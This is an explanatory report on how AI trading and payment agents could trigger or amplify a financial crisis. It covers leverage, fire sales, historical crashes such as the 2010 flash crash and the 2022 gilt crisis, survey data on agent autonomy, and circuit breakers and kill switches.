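# How AI agents could trigger or amplify a financial crisis

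## Financial crises, and where AI agents act in finance today

In a financial crisis, banks or markets stop providing credit, payments or safe storage of money on a scale that harms the economy. Companies that cannot borrow cut orders and jobs, households lose access to their savings, and governments usually have to step in with emergency loans or guarantees. Crises tend to grow out of ordinary arrangements, above all borrowing, that work well as long as lenders and depositors do not all want their money back at once.

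AI agents are new to the financial system. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as placing trades or moving money, without approval for each step. How much agents could trigger or worsen a crisis depends partly on how financial crises already happen and partly on how much money the agents control. As of late 2026, large banks and trading firms still give agents little freedom to move money on their own, but at least one big US broker has begun offering trading agents to millions of ordinary customers.

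### Leverage, liquidity and runs

Leverage means buying assets partly with borrowed money, so a small fall in price removes a large share of the owner's capital. A fund that buys $100 million of bonds with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of loans loses a fifth of its capital when the bonds fall by 2%. The percentage loss of capital equals the percentage fall in price multiplied by the leverage ratio (assets divided by capital, here 10).

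Liquidity is how easily someone can sell an asset without moving its price, or meet payments when they fall due. An investor can sell $1 million of US government bonds in minutes at close to the quoted price, while a house of the same value may take months to sell. A profitable firm can lack liquidity in the second sense if its customers pay after ninety days and it doesn't have the cash to pay wages on Friday.

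Maturity mismatch means funding long-term assets with short-term money. For example, a bank may fund a 25-year home loan with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. Turning short-term deposits into long-term loans is much of what banks are for, but it makes every bank dependent on most of its depositors leaving their money in.

A margin call is a lender's demand for more cash or securities after the assets behind a loan have lost value. In the example above, the bonds are now worth $98 million against a loan of $90 million, so the lender may ask for $2 million by the evening to restore its cushion. If the money does not arrive, the lender may sell the bonds.

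A fire sale is forced selling at depressed prices, which lowers the value of the same assets held by others. When a fund sells bonds to meet a margin call, the same bonds held by a pension fund also lose value, even if the pension fund never borrowed.

In a run, people withdraw their money because they fear being last in the queue, and their withdrawals lead others to do the same. For example, when depositors hear that a bank has lost money on bonds and take their savings out, the bank has to sell more bonds at a loss to pay them, which gives the remaining depositors more reason to leave.

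These mechanisms reinforce one another. Suppose the fund's lenders require a leverage ratio of 10. After the 2% fall, the fund has $8 million of capital, which supports $80 million of bonds, so it must sell $18 million of its $98 million, about 18% of the holding, and repay loans with the proceeds. If that sale pushes the price down by another 1%, the fund loses a further $0.8 million and must sell $7.2 million more. The process stops when buyers who have cash and aren't under pressure from lenders step in. It becomes dangerous when those buyers are few, slow, or waiting for prices to fall further.

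### Crashes and crises, triggers and amplifiers

A crash is a large, fast fall in prices. It becomes a crisis only if the losses reach institutions that others rely on for credit, payments or safekeeping. Many crashes do not become crises. US share prices fell by more than a fifth on one day in October 1987, for example, and no banking crisis followed. Losing 20% makes an unleveraged investor poorer, but it leaves a bank that has borrowed ten times its capital unable to repay its depositors in full.

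A trigger starts the losses or withdrawals in a crisis, and an amplifier makes those already under way larger or faster. An agent that misread a news report and sold a bank's shares in bulk would be a trigger. If thousands of agents then sold because the price was falling, they would be amplifiers, as would a margin call. A trigger usually requires something to go wrong, but an amplifier can consist entirely of systems that work as designed. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system as a whole, made this last point about deposits and investments in November 2026.

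A fall in the value of AI companies is a separate risk, and it matters here only as a shock to which AI agents might react. In the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* of November 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) noted that current valuations depend on very ambitious earnings expectations, that AI-related firms keep adding debt, and that circular financing makes the real demand for their products hard to gauge. Valuations could fall for these reasons even if no AI agent had ever placed a trade.

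### Three kinds of automated trader

Computers have traded for decades. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) sorts financial automation by how much of the work machines do. They first carried out rules, then made predictions, and now handle the whole sequence from gathering information to acting on it. For studying crises, it is more useful to sort systems by how they arrive at a trade.

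Fixed-rule trading algorithms follow instructions that a programmer wrote. A typical one splits an order for a million shares into small pieces and feeds them into the market over an afternoon to avoid moving the price. Another sells when the price drops below a set level. Such a program may act in a fraction of a second, but it responds only to the quantities in its rule, and its owner can read the rule and work out what the program will do in a given case. It is much harder to predict how hundreds of these programs will interact.

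Reinforcement-learning traders learn a trading rule by trial and error from profits and losses. At each step the program takes in numbers, such as recent prices and its own holdings, and chooses to buy, sell or wait. The training procedure uses the resulting profit or loss as a score and adjusts the program to make choices that scored well more likely in similar situations. After many rounds, often in a simulated market, the result is a rule that no person wrote and that may be hard to put into words. These traders need not understand language, and a bank's profit warning affects them only once it has moved a price or another system has turned it into a number. Gong's survey of the literature includes research on reinforcement-learning trading from as far back as 2001. Trading firms keep their strategies secret, so it is hard for outsiders to establish how much real money such programs manage.

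An LLM agent runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on vast amounts of text that can read news, reason and use software tools. Gong describes four layers in these agents. The first takes in data, which may include prices, company filings, news and the firm's own records. In the second, the model reasons about the data, often with help from forecasting programs. The third produces what Gong calls a decision object, such as a proposed trade with a risk estimate and an explanation. The fourth connects the proposal to the systems that place orders and to their limits, approvals and emergency stops.

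Three abilities set LLM agents apart from both of the older kinds. They read text, so a court ruling or a rumour can lead to a trade with no analyst in between. They use tools, so the same agent can search the web, run a calculation, log in to a broker and send an order. And they follow loosely worded goals. A customer can type "keep my spare cash somewhere safe that pays more", and the agent can compare banks' rates, look up reports on the banks' health and make the transfer. No programmer has defined "safe", so what counts as safe depends on how the model interprets the text it finds. This makes the agent flexible, but it also makes its behaviour hard to list in advance.

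In practice firms mix the three. An LLM agent may choose a trade and pass it to a fixed-rule algorithm that places the order in small pieces.

An agent's effect on the market also depends on the approval rules and limits between its decision and the order. Gong writes this as *q* = Λ(*D*; *A*, *S*), where *D* is the agent's decision, *q* is the action that reaches the market, and Λ represents all the rules and limits that turn the decision into the action. *A*, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent may act without a person, and *S* measures how well the firm or its regulators can follow and interrupt the agent. Two banks could run the same model and get the same advice to sell, yet affect prices quite differently because one sends the order at once and the other waits for a signature. Gong uses the formula to organise the problem and has not fitted it to data, but it does show that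 *A* is the quantity to look for in surveys of present use.

### How much freedom UK firms give their agents

The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority and published on 26 October. The survey received 196 replies from banks, insurers, investment firms and other providers, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), and 105 of these firms completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions on agents. Those 105 firms described their agents as follows.

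| What the agent may do | Share of firms with such agents |
|---|---|
| Support a decision that stays with a person | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, so that a person must approve certain actions | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy, starting and completing actions with little live human involvement | 2% |

The shares overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. The 80% figure that headlines quote is almost no guide to whether agents control money, and 2% of 105 firms is two firms. The most common agents help with office work and programming. DIGIT reports that, even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, the activities that matter most for a crisis. Agents that write to customers are spreading faster, from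 16% of firms now to 34% with planned launches.

These results are limited as evidence about crisis risk. Firms reported on themselves, and the two regulators present the answers as evidence about the participants, not the whole industry. More important, the percentages count firms, not money. Two firms with broadly autonomous agents could be two small lenders or two of the largest banks in London, and the danger would be far greater if they were the large banks.

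The trend in AI use is clearer than its level. The share of responding firms that use AI of any kind rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, though different firms answered each time. The kind of AI they use has also changed. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, foundation models (large general-purpose models, including LLMs) made up 17% of uses. By 2026 generative AI, a similar but not identical category, made up 56% of reported systems.

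Controls have not kept pace everywhere. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had a firm-wide policy or standard for AI, but only about half reported continuous monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material to their business, up from 35% two years before, and the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. Only 24% of firms claimed deep knowledge of the third-party systems they use, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article on the survey.

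### Trading firms and small investors

Evidence about the big trading houses is thinner. 凤凰网 relays a *Financial Times* report of 13 November 2026 that the banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. This agrees with the UK survey. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) also concludes from that survey that autonomous trading and execution by AI remain limited. The account of the four firms' rules is second-hand, and the reported limits would still let agents find, rank and draft trades for a person to approve.

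The protection that approval gives depends on the person. An employee who accepts a hundred proposals a day will probably stop examining each one. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a global survey, lists "collective forgetting" among the risks, meaning that staff lose the skill of stepping in by hand, which is the skill a firm needs most in a crisis. A rule that people make the final decision can therefore become less effective even if the firm keeps following it.

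Retail investors have fewer such rules around them. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting technically skilled customers connect their own AI agents to its platform, and by late September more than 150,000 had done so, about one in two hundred of its roughly 30 million users (Robinhood, 2026). On 29 September it announced Robinhood Agents, which sit inside its app, analyse the market, build strategies and trade around the clock. This product could reach far more customers because it requires no technical skill. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*Robinhood发布可离线自动交易的AI智能体，面向近3000万普通投资者*, 2026), a customer names the agent, opens a dedicated account for it, picks one of three models (two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic) and gives instructions in plain language. A forthcoming feature called Loops will let the agent repeat an options strategy while its owner is asleep or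 offline.

Some details of this launch matter more for financial stability than the number of users. Customers choose from three models, so a very large group of investors could end up with advice from very few sources. The dedicated account limits risk by keeping the agent's trading separate from the customer's other holdings. Robinhood also plans to offer weekend share trading and, for eligible US customers, perpetual futures, which are contracts that track a price without expiring and that traders commonly buy with leverage. Agents that trade options or futures can lose money much faster than agents that buy shares outright. The agents' importance will depend on how much money customers entrust to them, which can't be worked out from the number of accounts.

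### Payments and deposits

Payments are the other area where an agent can move money directly. Banks pay each other through settlement systems, such as Fedwire in the United States and CHAPS in the United Kingdom, that complete each large payment individually and immediately. To pay, a bank needs funds at the central bank, which it borrows against collateral. Because collateral is costly, the bank's cash managers delay some payments until money comes in from other banks. If they keep too little money available, their payments wait, the banks expecting those payments wait as well, and in extreme situations payments can stop across the whole system.

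Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, tested whether a general-purpose LLM, OpenAI's o3, could act as a cash manager. In one scenario it had a limit of $10, two $1 payments in the queue and some chance that an urgent $10 payment would arrive in the next period. Paying the two small sums would have left $8, too little for the urgent payment, and the model held them back. When incoming money was likely, the model set aside less of the bank's own funds at the start. Its answers became slightly less consistent as the scenarios grew more complicated. In a separate exercise, an agent filled in a questionnaire of such cases unaided and referred the suspicious-looking ones to a human.

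This was an experiment with imaginary money. Aldasoro and Desai sort payment software into five levels, from a tool that only sends alerts to an agent that runs the entire process, and they tested mainly the second level, where the model recommends and a person acts. The prudence they observed can also hurt other banks, because a bank that delays payments keeps cash from banks that may be counting on it. They tested one bank at a time and leave the behaviour of many such agents together to later research. Rule-based programs already handle small, non-urgent payments at some banks, so using an LLM would extend an existing practice.

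Households seem willing to let AI handle the dull parts of their finances but wary of letting it do the rest. *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (Ingham, 2026) reports a poll by the research firm Attest in which few people would let an AI assistant move their savings or trade their investments. Governments and firms are nonetheless preparing for agents that make payments. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* lists payments by agents as an emerging use, and according to a review covered by CIO Dive, some financial firms may let customers' agents act directly on their systems.

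The Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited at present, Business Quarter reports, and it noted that some institutions restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts. Several legal questions also remain open, including who compensates the customer when an agent moves money wrongly. The bank first has to establish which system gave the order, for whom, and with what authority. Banks that keep outside agents away from accounts avoid that dispute and also prevent those agents from moving deposits out quickly.

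## How a sudden market fall becomes a crisis, or does not

Several of the sharpest market falls of the past forty years involved automated trading, and regulators have reconstructed some of them almost second by second. Most ended within a day or a week and did no lasting damage to credit or payments. But in September 2022, the Bank of England had to buy UK government bonds to stop a fall in their price.

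### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A flash crash is a very fast price fall that largely reverses within minutes or hours. The best-documented one hit US share markets on an afternoon when worries about Greek government debt had already pushed the main indices down by more than 4%. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index, and selling them protected the company against a fall in the value of the shares it kept.

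*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces what happened next. The company's fixed-rule algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They built up a net holding of only about 3,300 contracts and then started selling too. As they passed contracts back and forth among themselves, trading volume rose, and the algorithm sold faster in response. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, and added only about 200 to their holdings.

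Trading volume was heavy, but buyers were scarce. Standing orders to buy E-minis shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell 1.7% in fifteen seconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed and the price began to recover, although the algorithm kept selling for several more minutes. It completed the whole order in about twenty minutes. Earlier, when the same company had combined manual trading with algorithms that did take price and time into account, selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

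The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically because prices had moved so far, and some firms withdrew while their staff checked whether the data were real. With so few buyers and sellers left, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier, some at a cent and some at $100,000 a share. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. Most prices had returned to normal by 3 pm.

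*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and colleagues, 2017) used records that identified each account to compare E-mini trades on 6 May with those of the previous three days. The most active high-frequency traders didn't start the fall, and they traded during the crash as they had on the earlier days. But they routinely took the last contracts available at a price just before it moved, which adds to the pressure when somebody else is selling heavily. They were also willing to hold very few contracts overnight, or even for an hour, compared with an order of 75,000. A crash can therefore happen without any malfunction among the fast traders.

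The harm was limited because prices recovered before most lenders would have asked for cash. Investors who sold at the bottom lost money, but no bank or clearing house got into difficulty.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later a faulty program nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a large US broker. On 1 August 2012 the firm was introducing new code on the eight servers that sent out its customers' orders, but a technician had not installed it on one of them, according to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function the firm had since abandoned. When the market opened, the server without the new code started running that function, which kept sending small orders because it no longer received the count of completed trades.

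Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without having them. It lost more than $460 million. Engineers trying to fix the fault made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the old function to run on those as well.

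Prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. The broad market hardly reacted because nobody else's programs joined in. A group of investors put $400 million into Knight within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year. Knight's shareholders lost heavily, but the firm had no depositors who could run or chain of lenders forced to sell the same assets.

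### Other falls that markets absorbed

The crash of 19 October 1987 did more damage. The Dow Jones index lost 22.6% that day. At the time, many large investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling share futures as the market falls. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady estimated in 1988 that $60 to $90 billion of shares were protected this way. Each investor's plan made sense if the others did not sell at the same time. Danielsson (2026), in the *Artificial Intelligence* chapter of his London School of Economics lectures on financial stability, counts portfolio insurance and programme trading among the contributors to the crash. The next day, two securities firms waited hours for about $1.5 billion that a clearing house owed them, and rumours of failures spread. That morning the Federal Reserve announced that it stood ready to supply cash to the financial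 system. It also pressed banks to keep lending to brokers, which they did. It is hard to know how the week would have ended without the announcement.

In August 2007, selling by quantitative hedge funds hardly showed in the main share indices. These funds choose shares with statistical models, and they had arrived at similar holdings. Some of them began to sell, probably to raise cash. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of this kind with borrowed money. It lost about a quarter of its capital between 7 and 9 August, then gained 23.7% on the 10th. Funds that could hold on until then recovered much of their loss, unlike those that had already sold. On 13 August, Goldman Sachs announced that it and other investors were putting $3 billion into one of its own funds.

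Sudden price moves later hit two markets that people had thought too large for them. On 15 October 2014 the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within twelve minutes, without any obvious news. On 7 October 2016 the pound lost about 9% against the dollar shortly after midnight in London, when few dealers were at work, and quickly regained most of the loss. In both cases the firms that usually quote prices offered to trade much smaller amounts as the move went on.

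In August 2024, weak US employment figures and a rise in Japanese interest rates led investors to close trades they had financed by borrowing cheaply in yen. Japan's Nikkei index fell by 12.4% on 5 August, its largest one-day fall since 1987, and rose by about 10% the next day. Borrowed money amplified the fall, but the lenders got their money back and buyers with their own cash came in quickly.

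### The gilt crisis of 2022

Pension funds hold many UK government bonds, called gilts, because long-term bonds match long-term pension promises. Before 2022, many pension schemes used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which bought extra gilts with borrowed money and put up gilts as security. When yields rose, meaning that gilt prices fell, these funds had to provide more security or reduce their holdings.

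On 23 September 2022 the UK government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Long-dated gilt prices fell faster than in any period since at least 2000. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds asked pension schemes for cash, but in funds that pooled many small schemes the request had to go to trustees who could take days to respond. The funds sold gilts in the meantime, prices fell again, and the next request for cash was larger. The Bank of England later told Parliament that the funds might have had to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts in a short time, in a market where trading had recently averaged about £12 billion a day.

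On 28 September the Bank began buying bonds, offering to purchase up to £65 billion over thirteen working days. It bought £19.3 billion of bonds and had sold them all by January 2023. The yield on thirty-year gilts fell by about a percentage point on the day of the announcement.

Most of the pension schemes were solvent throughout, but they lacked cash by the deadline. Higher yields made their future payments cheaper in today's money, so on paper many schemes were better off than before. The damage had also begun to reach ordinary borrowers. Mortgage lenders withdrew hundreds of offers that week because they couldn't tell what a fixed-rate loan should cost. Prices moved over days, more slowly than in 2010, but the falls were dangerous because each one created a new obligation to sell.

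### How forced sales feed on themselves

The earlier example of a fund with assets of 100 and capital of 10 can show when that process stops by itself. After a 2% fall in prices, the fund must sell 18 to bring its leverage ratio back to 10, which leaves it with assets of 80 and capital of 8. Suppose this time that a sale of 18 lowers the price by 0.5% and that other sales lower it in proportion.

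The fund loses 0.4 on its remaining 80 and has to sell another 3.6. This lowers the price by 0.1%, a fifth of the previous fall, and each later fall is about a fifth of the one before. All the further falls add up to roughly 0.6%, and then the selling stops.

Now let ten identical funds meet the same 2% fall. They sell 180 between them, and the price drops by 5%.

| Step | Price fall with one fund | Its forced sale | Its capital | Price fall with ten funds | Forced sale by each | Capital of each |
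|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial shock | 2% | 18 | 8 | 2% | 18 | 8 |
| Second fall | 0.5% | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5% | 36 | 4 |
| Third fall | 0.1% | 0.7 | 7.5 | 10% | everything left | 0 |

By the third fall, the ten funds have no capital left. The price is about 16% below where it started, after a shock of 2%, and the lenders bear any further loss.

Whether each fall is larger or smaller than the one before depends on the ratio

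*r* = *n* × (*L* − 1) × *A* × *k*,

where *n* is the number of funds that sell together, *L* is their leverage ratio, *A* is what each of them holds, and *k* is the fraction by which the price falls for each unit sold. In the example *k* is 0.5% divided by 18. With holdings of 80 the ratio is 0.2 for one fund and 2 for ten, and the borderline value of 1 comes at five funds. Below 1 the spiral dies out. Above 1 it grows until the funds run out of assets or somebody else starts buying.

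The formula simplifies real markets. Bargain hunters appear when prices have fallen far enough, which lowers *k*. But lenders often demand more security during a fall, and this forces sales that the formula leaves out. Funds also differ in what they hold and in how long their lenders will wait. The calculation is still useful because it isolates the quantities that matter. It also shows why a supervisor who examines one fund at a time can find nothing wrong, since each of the ten would pass the test alone.

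### Why the state of the system matters more than the shock

The formula for *r* does not include the size of the first fall. A shock of 4% instead of 2% doubles the early losses, but whether the losses grow or fade depends on leverage, how many funds act together, and how many buyers there are. Danielsson makes this argument about financial stability in general. A shock that banks and markets can manage on a calm day may become systemic during a shortage of cash, because the shock and the shortage make each other worse. He calls this the double coincidence. His examples of bad days are 1 October 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and 16 March 2020, when the start of the Covid pandemic made investors everywhere seek cash.

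In his explanation, financial institutions try to make profits on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and try to survive on the remaining day. When a shock arrives, each one can stay, by holding its assets or even buying more, or run, by selling and withdrawing loans. Staying is better after a mild shock, because prices will recover, but an institution whose survival is in doubt does better to run before the others. A bank that buys during a fall on a calm day may therefore sell during the same fall in a bad week. In the formula, both *n* and *k* rise, because the seller used to be one of the buyers.

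The size of a shock still matters, because a large fall can push funds past limits that a small one would not have reached, which changes the state of the system. A harder objection is that this state is much easier to describe afterwards. The Bank of England looked at the leverage of pension funds in 2018, four years before it had to rescue the gilt market, but it could not tell from this when or how badly the weakness would matter. Danielsson himself thinks crises tend to start where supervisors aren't looking. His argument is more useful for ranking dangers than for predicting when they will occur.

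### The state of markets in late 2026

#### Government bonds

Hedge funds have taken over part of the role that LDI funds had in 2022. They borrow in the repo market, where a fund sells a bond and promises to buy it back shortly afterwards at a slightly higher price, in effect taking a short loan secured on the bond. Many use the money for the basis trade, which means buying a bond and selling a future on it to earn a price difference so small that the trade is only worthwhile with heavy borrowing.

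Hedge funds' net borrowing against gilts reached nearly £100 billion in November 2025, and a small number of funds accounted for more than 90% of it, according to Finadium's *BoE stability report highlights gilt repo*. Most of these funds had US managers and needed to renew their loans very often. The Bank of England warned that the funds might have to sell gilts in a fire sale if lenders stopped renewing the loans (Insurance Journal, 2025).

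War in the Middle East pushed up energy prices and bond yields from late February 2026, and hedge funds that were cutting their borrowing amplified the moves in gilts. Unlike in 2022, the market coped without central bank purchases. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) credits repo markets that kept working and the larger safety margins that LDI funds and money market funds have built up in recent years. The comparison with 2022 supports the view that the state of the system decides the outcome, but the two shocks also differed in kind and speed, which may explain some of the difference.

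By November the funds had reduced their net borrowing against gilts somewhat, but their leverage remained high by historical standards. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) adds that sales by hedge funds cutting their debts probably contributed to a rise in French government bond yields, with little effect on gilts. The committee worries that because funds pursue similar trades in several countries at once, losses in one market could force sales in another.

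#### Shares after the US midterm elections

Hedge funds went into the autumn with a lot of borrowed money in shares. In mid-October the gross leverage of Goldman Sachs's hedge fund clients was 310%, meaning their combined bets on rising and falling prices were 3.1 times their capital. 赵's *夺路狂奔！对冲基金单周抛掉两年净买入* reports from the bank's figures that this was higher than on 94% of days in the previous five years. Over five trading days, the same clients had sold all the AI-related shares they had added, on balance, since the start of 2025.

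On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite index fell by 5.5% and an index of chip makers by 12%, after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections raised the prospect of closer scrutiny of AI and of delays to data centres (The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq*, 2026). That week hedge funds cut their risk at the fastest pace in more than a decade. In the United States, funds that bet on both rising and falling shares reduced their net leverage by five percentage points in a single session (Hedgeweek, *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*).

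By 23 November the Nasdaq 100 was 19.8% below its 6 October peak. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff* reports Goldman's estimate that trend-following funds, which buy rising assets and sell falling ones, sold $57 billion of shares in a month. Goldman's traders also put hedge fund leverage at its lowest in five years, though they may not have been measuring gross leverage, which had been so high in October.

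AI agents do not appear to have driven any of this. In Asia, managers who pick companies by studying their businesses led the selling in the first week of November, while quantitative funds were buying back shares they had bet against. Quantitative funds had also made money during the October falls. Trend-following funds work largely by rule, as portfolio insurers did in 1987. The episode is an example of how far people and older programs can amplify a fall without AI agents, and any effect of agents would add to that.

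The Financial Policy Committee concluded that hedge funds had amplified the falls but that spillovers to other markets were limited. Share prices rose on 27 November, although the S&P 500 and Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008 (The Korea Times, *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*, 2026). On 4 December the Nasdaq fell another 2.37% (The Brussels Times, *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*, 2026). Lower leverage makes the next forced sale smaller, but it also leaves lenders and investors more nervous, and other large institutions still hold many shares they could choose to sell.

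#### Leveraged funds in South Korea

A leveraged exchange-traded fund (ETF) trades on the stock exchange like a share and is designed to return a multiple of an asset's daily gain or loss. In May 2026 South Korea allowed funds that double the daily move in the share price of a single company, either Samsung Electronics or the chip maker SK hynix. The funds drew about 10 trillion won on their first day.

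To keep its promise, such a fund must adjust its position every day. If investors have put in 100, the fund needs an exposure of 200. After a 10% fall, the exposure is worth 180 and the investors' money 80, so the fund now needs an exposure of 160 and has to sell 20 before the close. The amount it sells is twice its assets multiplied by the percentage fall, and after a rise it buys in the same proportion. *Leveraged chip ETFs under scrutiny in Korea* (ANI, 2026) reports that the funds' combined assets peaked at 17.6 trillion won. A 10% fall from that level would have required them to sell about 3.5 trillion won in one afternoon. The funds have to make these trades whatever their managers think of the market, and other traders can work out in advance what the trades will be.

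Korean shares fell by 16% over two days in late July. On the second day, trading halted across the market for the ninth time that year, and the finance ministry apologised for launching leveraged single-stock funds without enough care (TVBS, *韓股兩天暴跌16% 個股槓桿ETF釀災官方致歉*, 2026). The authorities promised to cap the share of a private investor's portfolio that could go into these funds and to make trading them more expensive (The Straits Times, *South Korea steps up leverage ETF curbs after market rout*, 2026). Experts quoted in Lee's *Leveraged ETF fiasco weighs on Lee administration's economic team* (2026) doubted that the measures would calm the market.

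Another halt followed on 6 November, the day after the fall in US chip shares. Edaily's *동학개미도 서학개미도 '비명'…레버리지 ETF 최대 64% 추락* (2026) reports that in the preceding month private investors had put more than 2 trillion won into funds that double the moves of the main Korean indices, and that the funds had lost almost half their value. Households took very large losses, but these did not bring down a lender. Buyers of such funds can't lose more than they put in, and the funds have no depositors.

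### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts trading when prices move too far. The United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops share trading for fifteen minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 2010 crash led to separate limits for individual shares. South Korea halts its market for twenty minutes after an 8% fall.

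The five-second pause in 2010 is the best evidence in favour of trading halts. It interrupted an exchange among programs that had nothing to make them stop, and it gave other buyers time to notice that prices were far too low. The US market-wide halts of March 2020 had less effect. They were triggered on four days, and on one of them, 16 March, the S&P 500 still closed down 12%. Investors that month needed cash, which a fifteen-minute pause could not provide. Markets steadied after the Federal Reserve promised to buy bonds on a huge scale.

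A halt can also drive buyers away. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, when trading resumed after a pause, investors rushed to sell before the market closed, which it did about a minute later. Trading had lasted less than half an hour that day, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a mathematical model. In the model, investors who have borrowed money sell as the threshold approaches because they cannot adjust their positions while the market is closed, and their sales make the price more likely to reach the threshold.

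Halting one market can also disrupt another by removing prices that traders there rely on. During the fall of the pound in 2016, the Chicago exchange paused trading in sterling futures while trading in the currency itself continued. Some dealers relied on the futures price as a reference, and without it they stopped quoting or offered much worse prices. A similar problem arose on 24 August 2015, when nearly 1,300 halts in US shares and ETFs left traders unable to work out what many funds were worth. AI agents that can trade on several venues would add another problem, because an agent that cannot sell in one place may sell something similar in another.

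A kill switch cancels all of a single trading firm's open orders and blocks new ones. Since 2018, European Union rules have required every firm that uses algorithmic trading to have one. A kill switch could have helped Knight. The SEC found that the firm had no adequate control to stop its orders when its holdings exceeded its limits, and no procedure for staff to follow in such an event.

A kill switch stops new orders but leaves existing positions in place. After Knight's engineers cut off the faulty program, the firm still had nearly $7 billion of unwanted positions. A kill switch can also do harm if many firms use it at once. In the 2010 flash crash, automatic pauses protected individual trading firms but removed buyers that the market needed. A bank that switches off an AI agent halfway through a sequence of hedges may end up with more risk than it had at the start.

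Neither device covers much of the financial system. Gilts trade mainly between dealers, so no exchange can halt trading in them. Lenders can still demand cash while a market is closed. Bank deposits have no circuit breaker, and customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day in March 2023.

### Five conditions for a crisis

These episodes and the arithmetic of forced selling suggest five conditions under which AI agents could turn a market fall or a wave of withdrawals into a financial crisis.

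1. Agents control enough money. What counts as enough depends on how much buying the market can supply. In 2010 an order for $4.1 billion was too much for one of the world's busiest futures markets, while Knight's larger positions, spread over 154 stocks, left the market as a whole almost undisturbed. For agents the relevant amount is what they can move without a person's approval, in one market, on a bad day.

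2. They respond alike. In the spiral, only funds that sell together count towards *n*. Ten funds with different holdings and different lenders would behave more like ten separate funds, each with a ratio of 0.2. They need not copy one another or communicate, as the quantitative funds of 2007 found when they had reached the same positions independently.

3. They outrun the brakes. The brakes include trading halts, approval by staff, and the time that buyers and lenders need to arrange cash. Danielsson expects AI systems to react within milliseconds or seconds, margin calls to follow over hours or days, and official measures to take days or weeks. Speed alone did little harm in 2010 because the recovery was as fast as the fall. It becomes dangerous when agents can finish sales or withdrawals that nobody can reverse before anyone has had time to respond.

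4. Leveraged or run-prone institutions take the losses. The households that lost money on Korean ETFs had to accept the loss and nothing more. LDI funds had to sell. The institutions in question needn't use AI themselves, so a bank that has kept agents out of its own business can still suffer from what other people's agents do to the price of its bonds.

5. Official support comes too late or is too small. In 1987 the Federal Reserve acted the next morning. In 2022 the Bank of England had three working days, and that was only just enough. A central bank also has to work out whether a firm lacks cash or is insolvent before it decides what to lend, and this takes time even when everyone is in the office.

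Each of these is a matter of degree, and a change in one can offset a change in another. More leverage can make up for less money, and a slower sale can still do damage if official help is slower. The first three depend on how people build and use AI agents. The fourth and fifth were part of finance long before agents and can change independently of them, so the same agents could be harmless one year and dangerous the next.

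## Herding when traders share the same AI models

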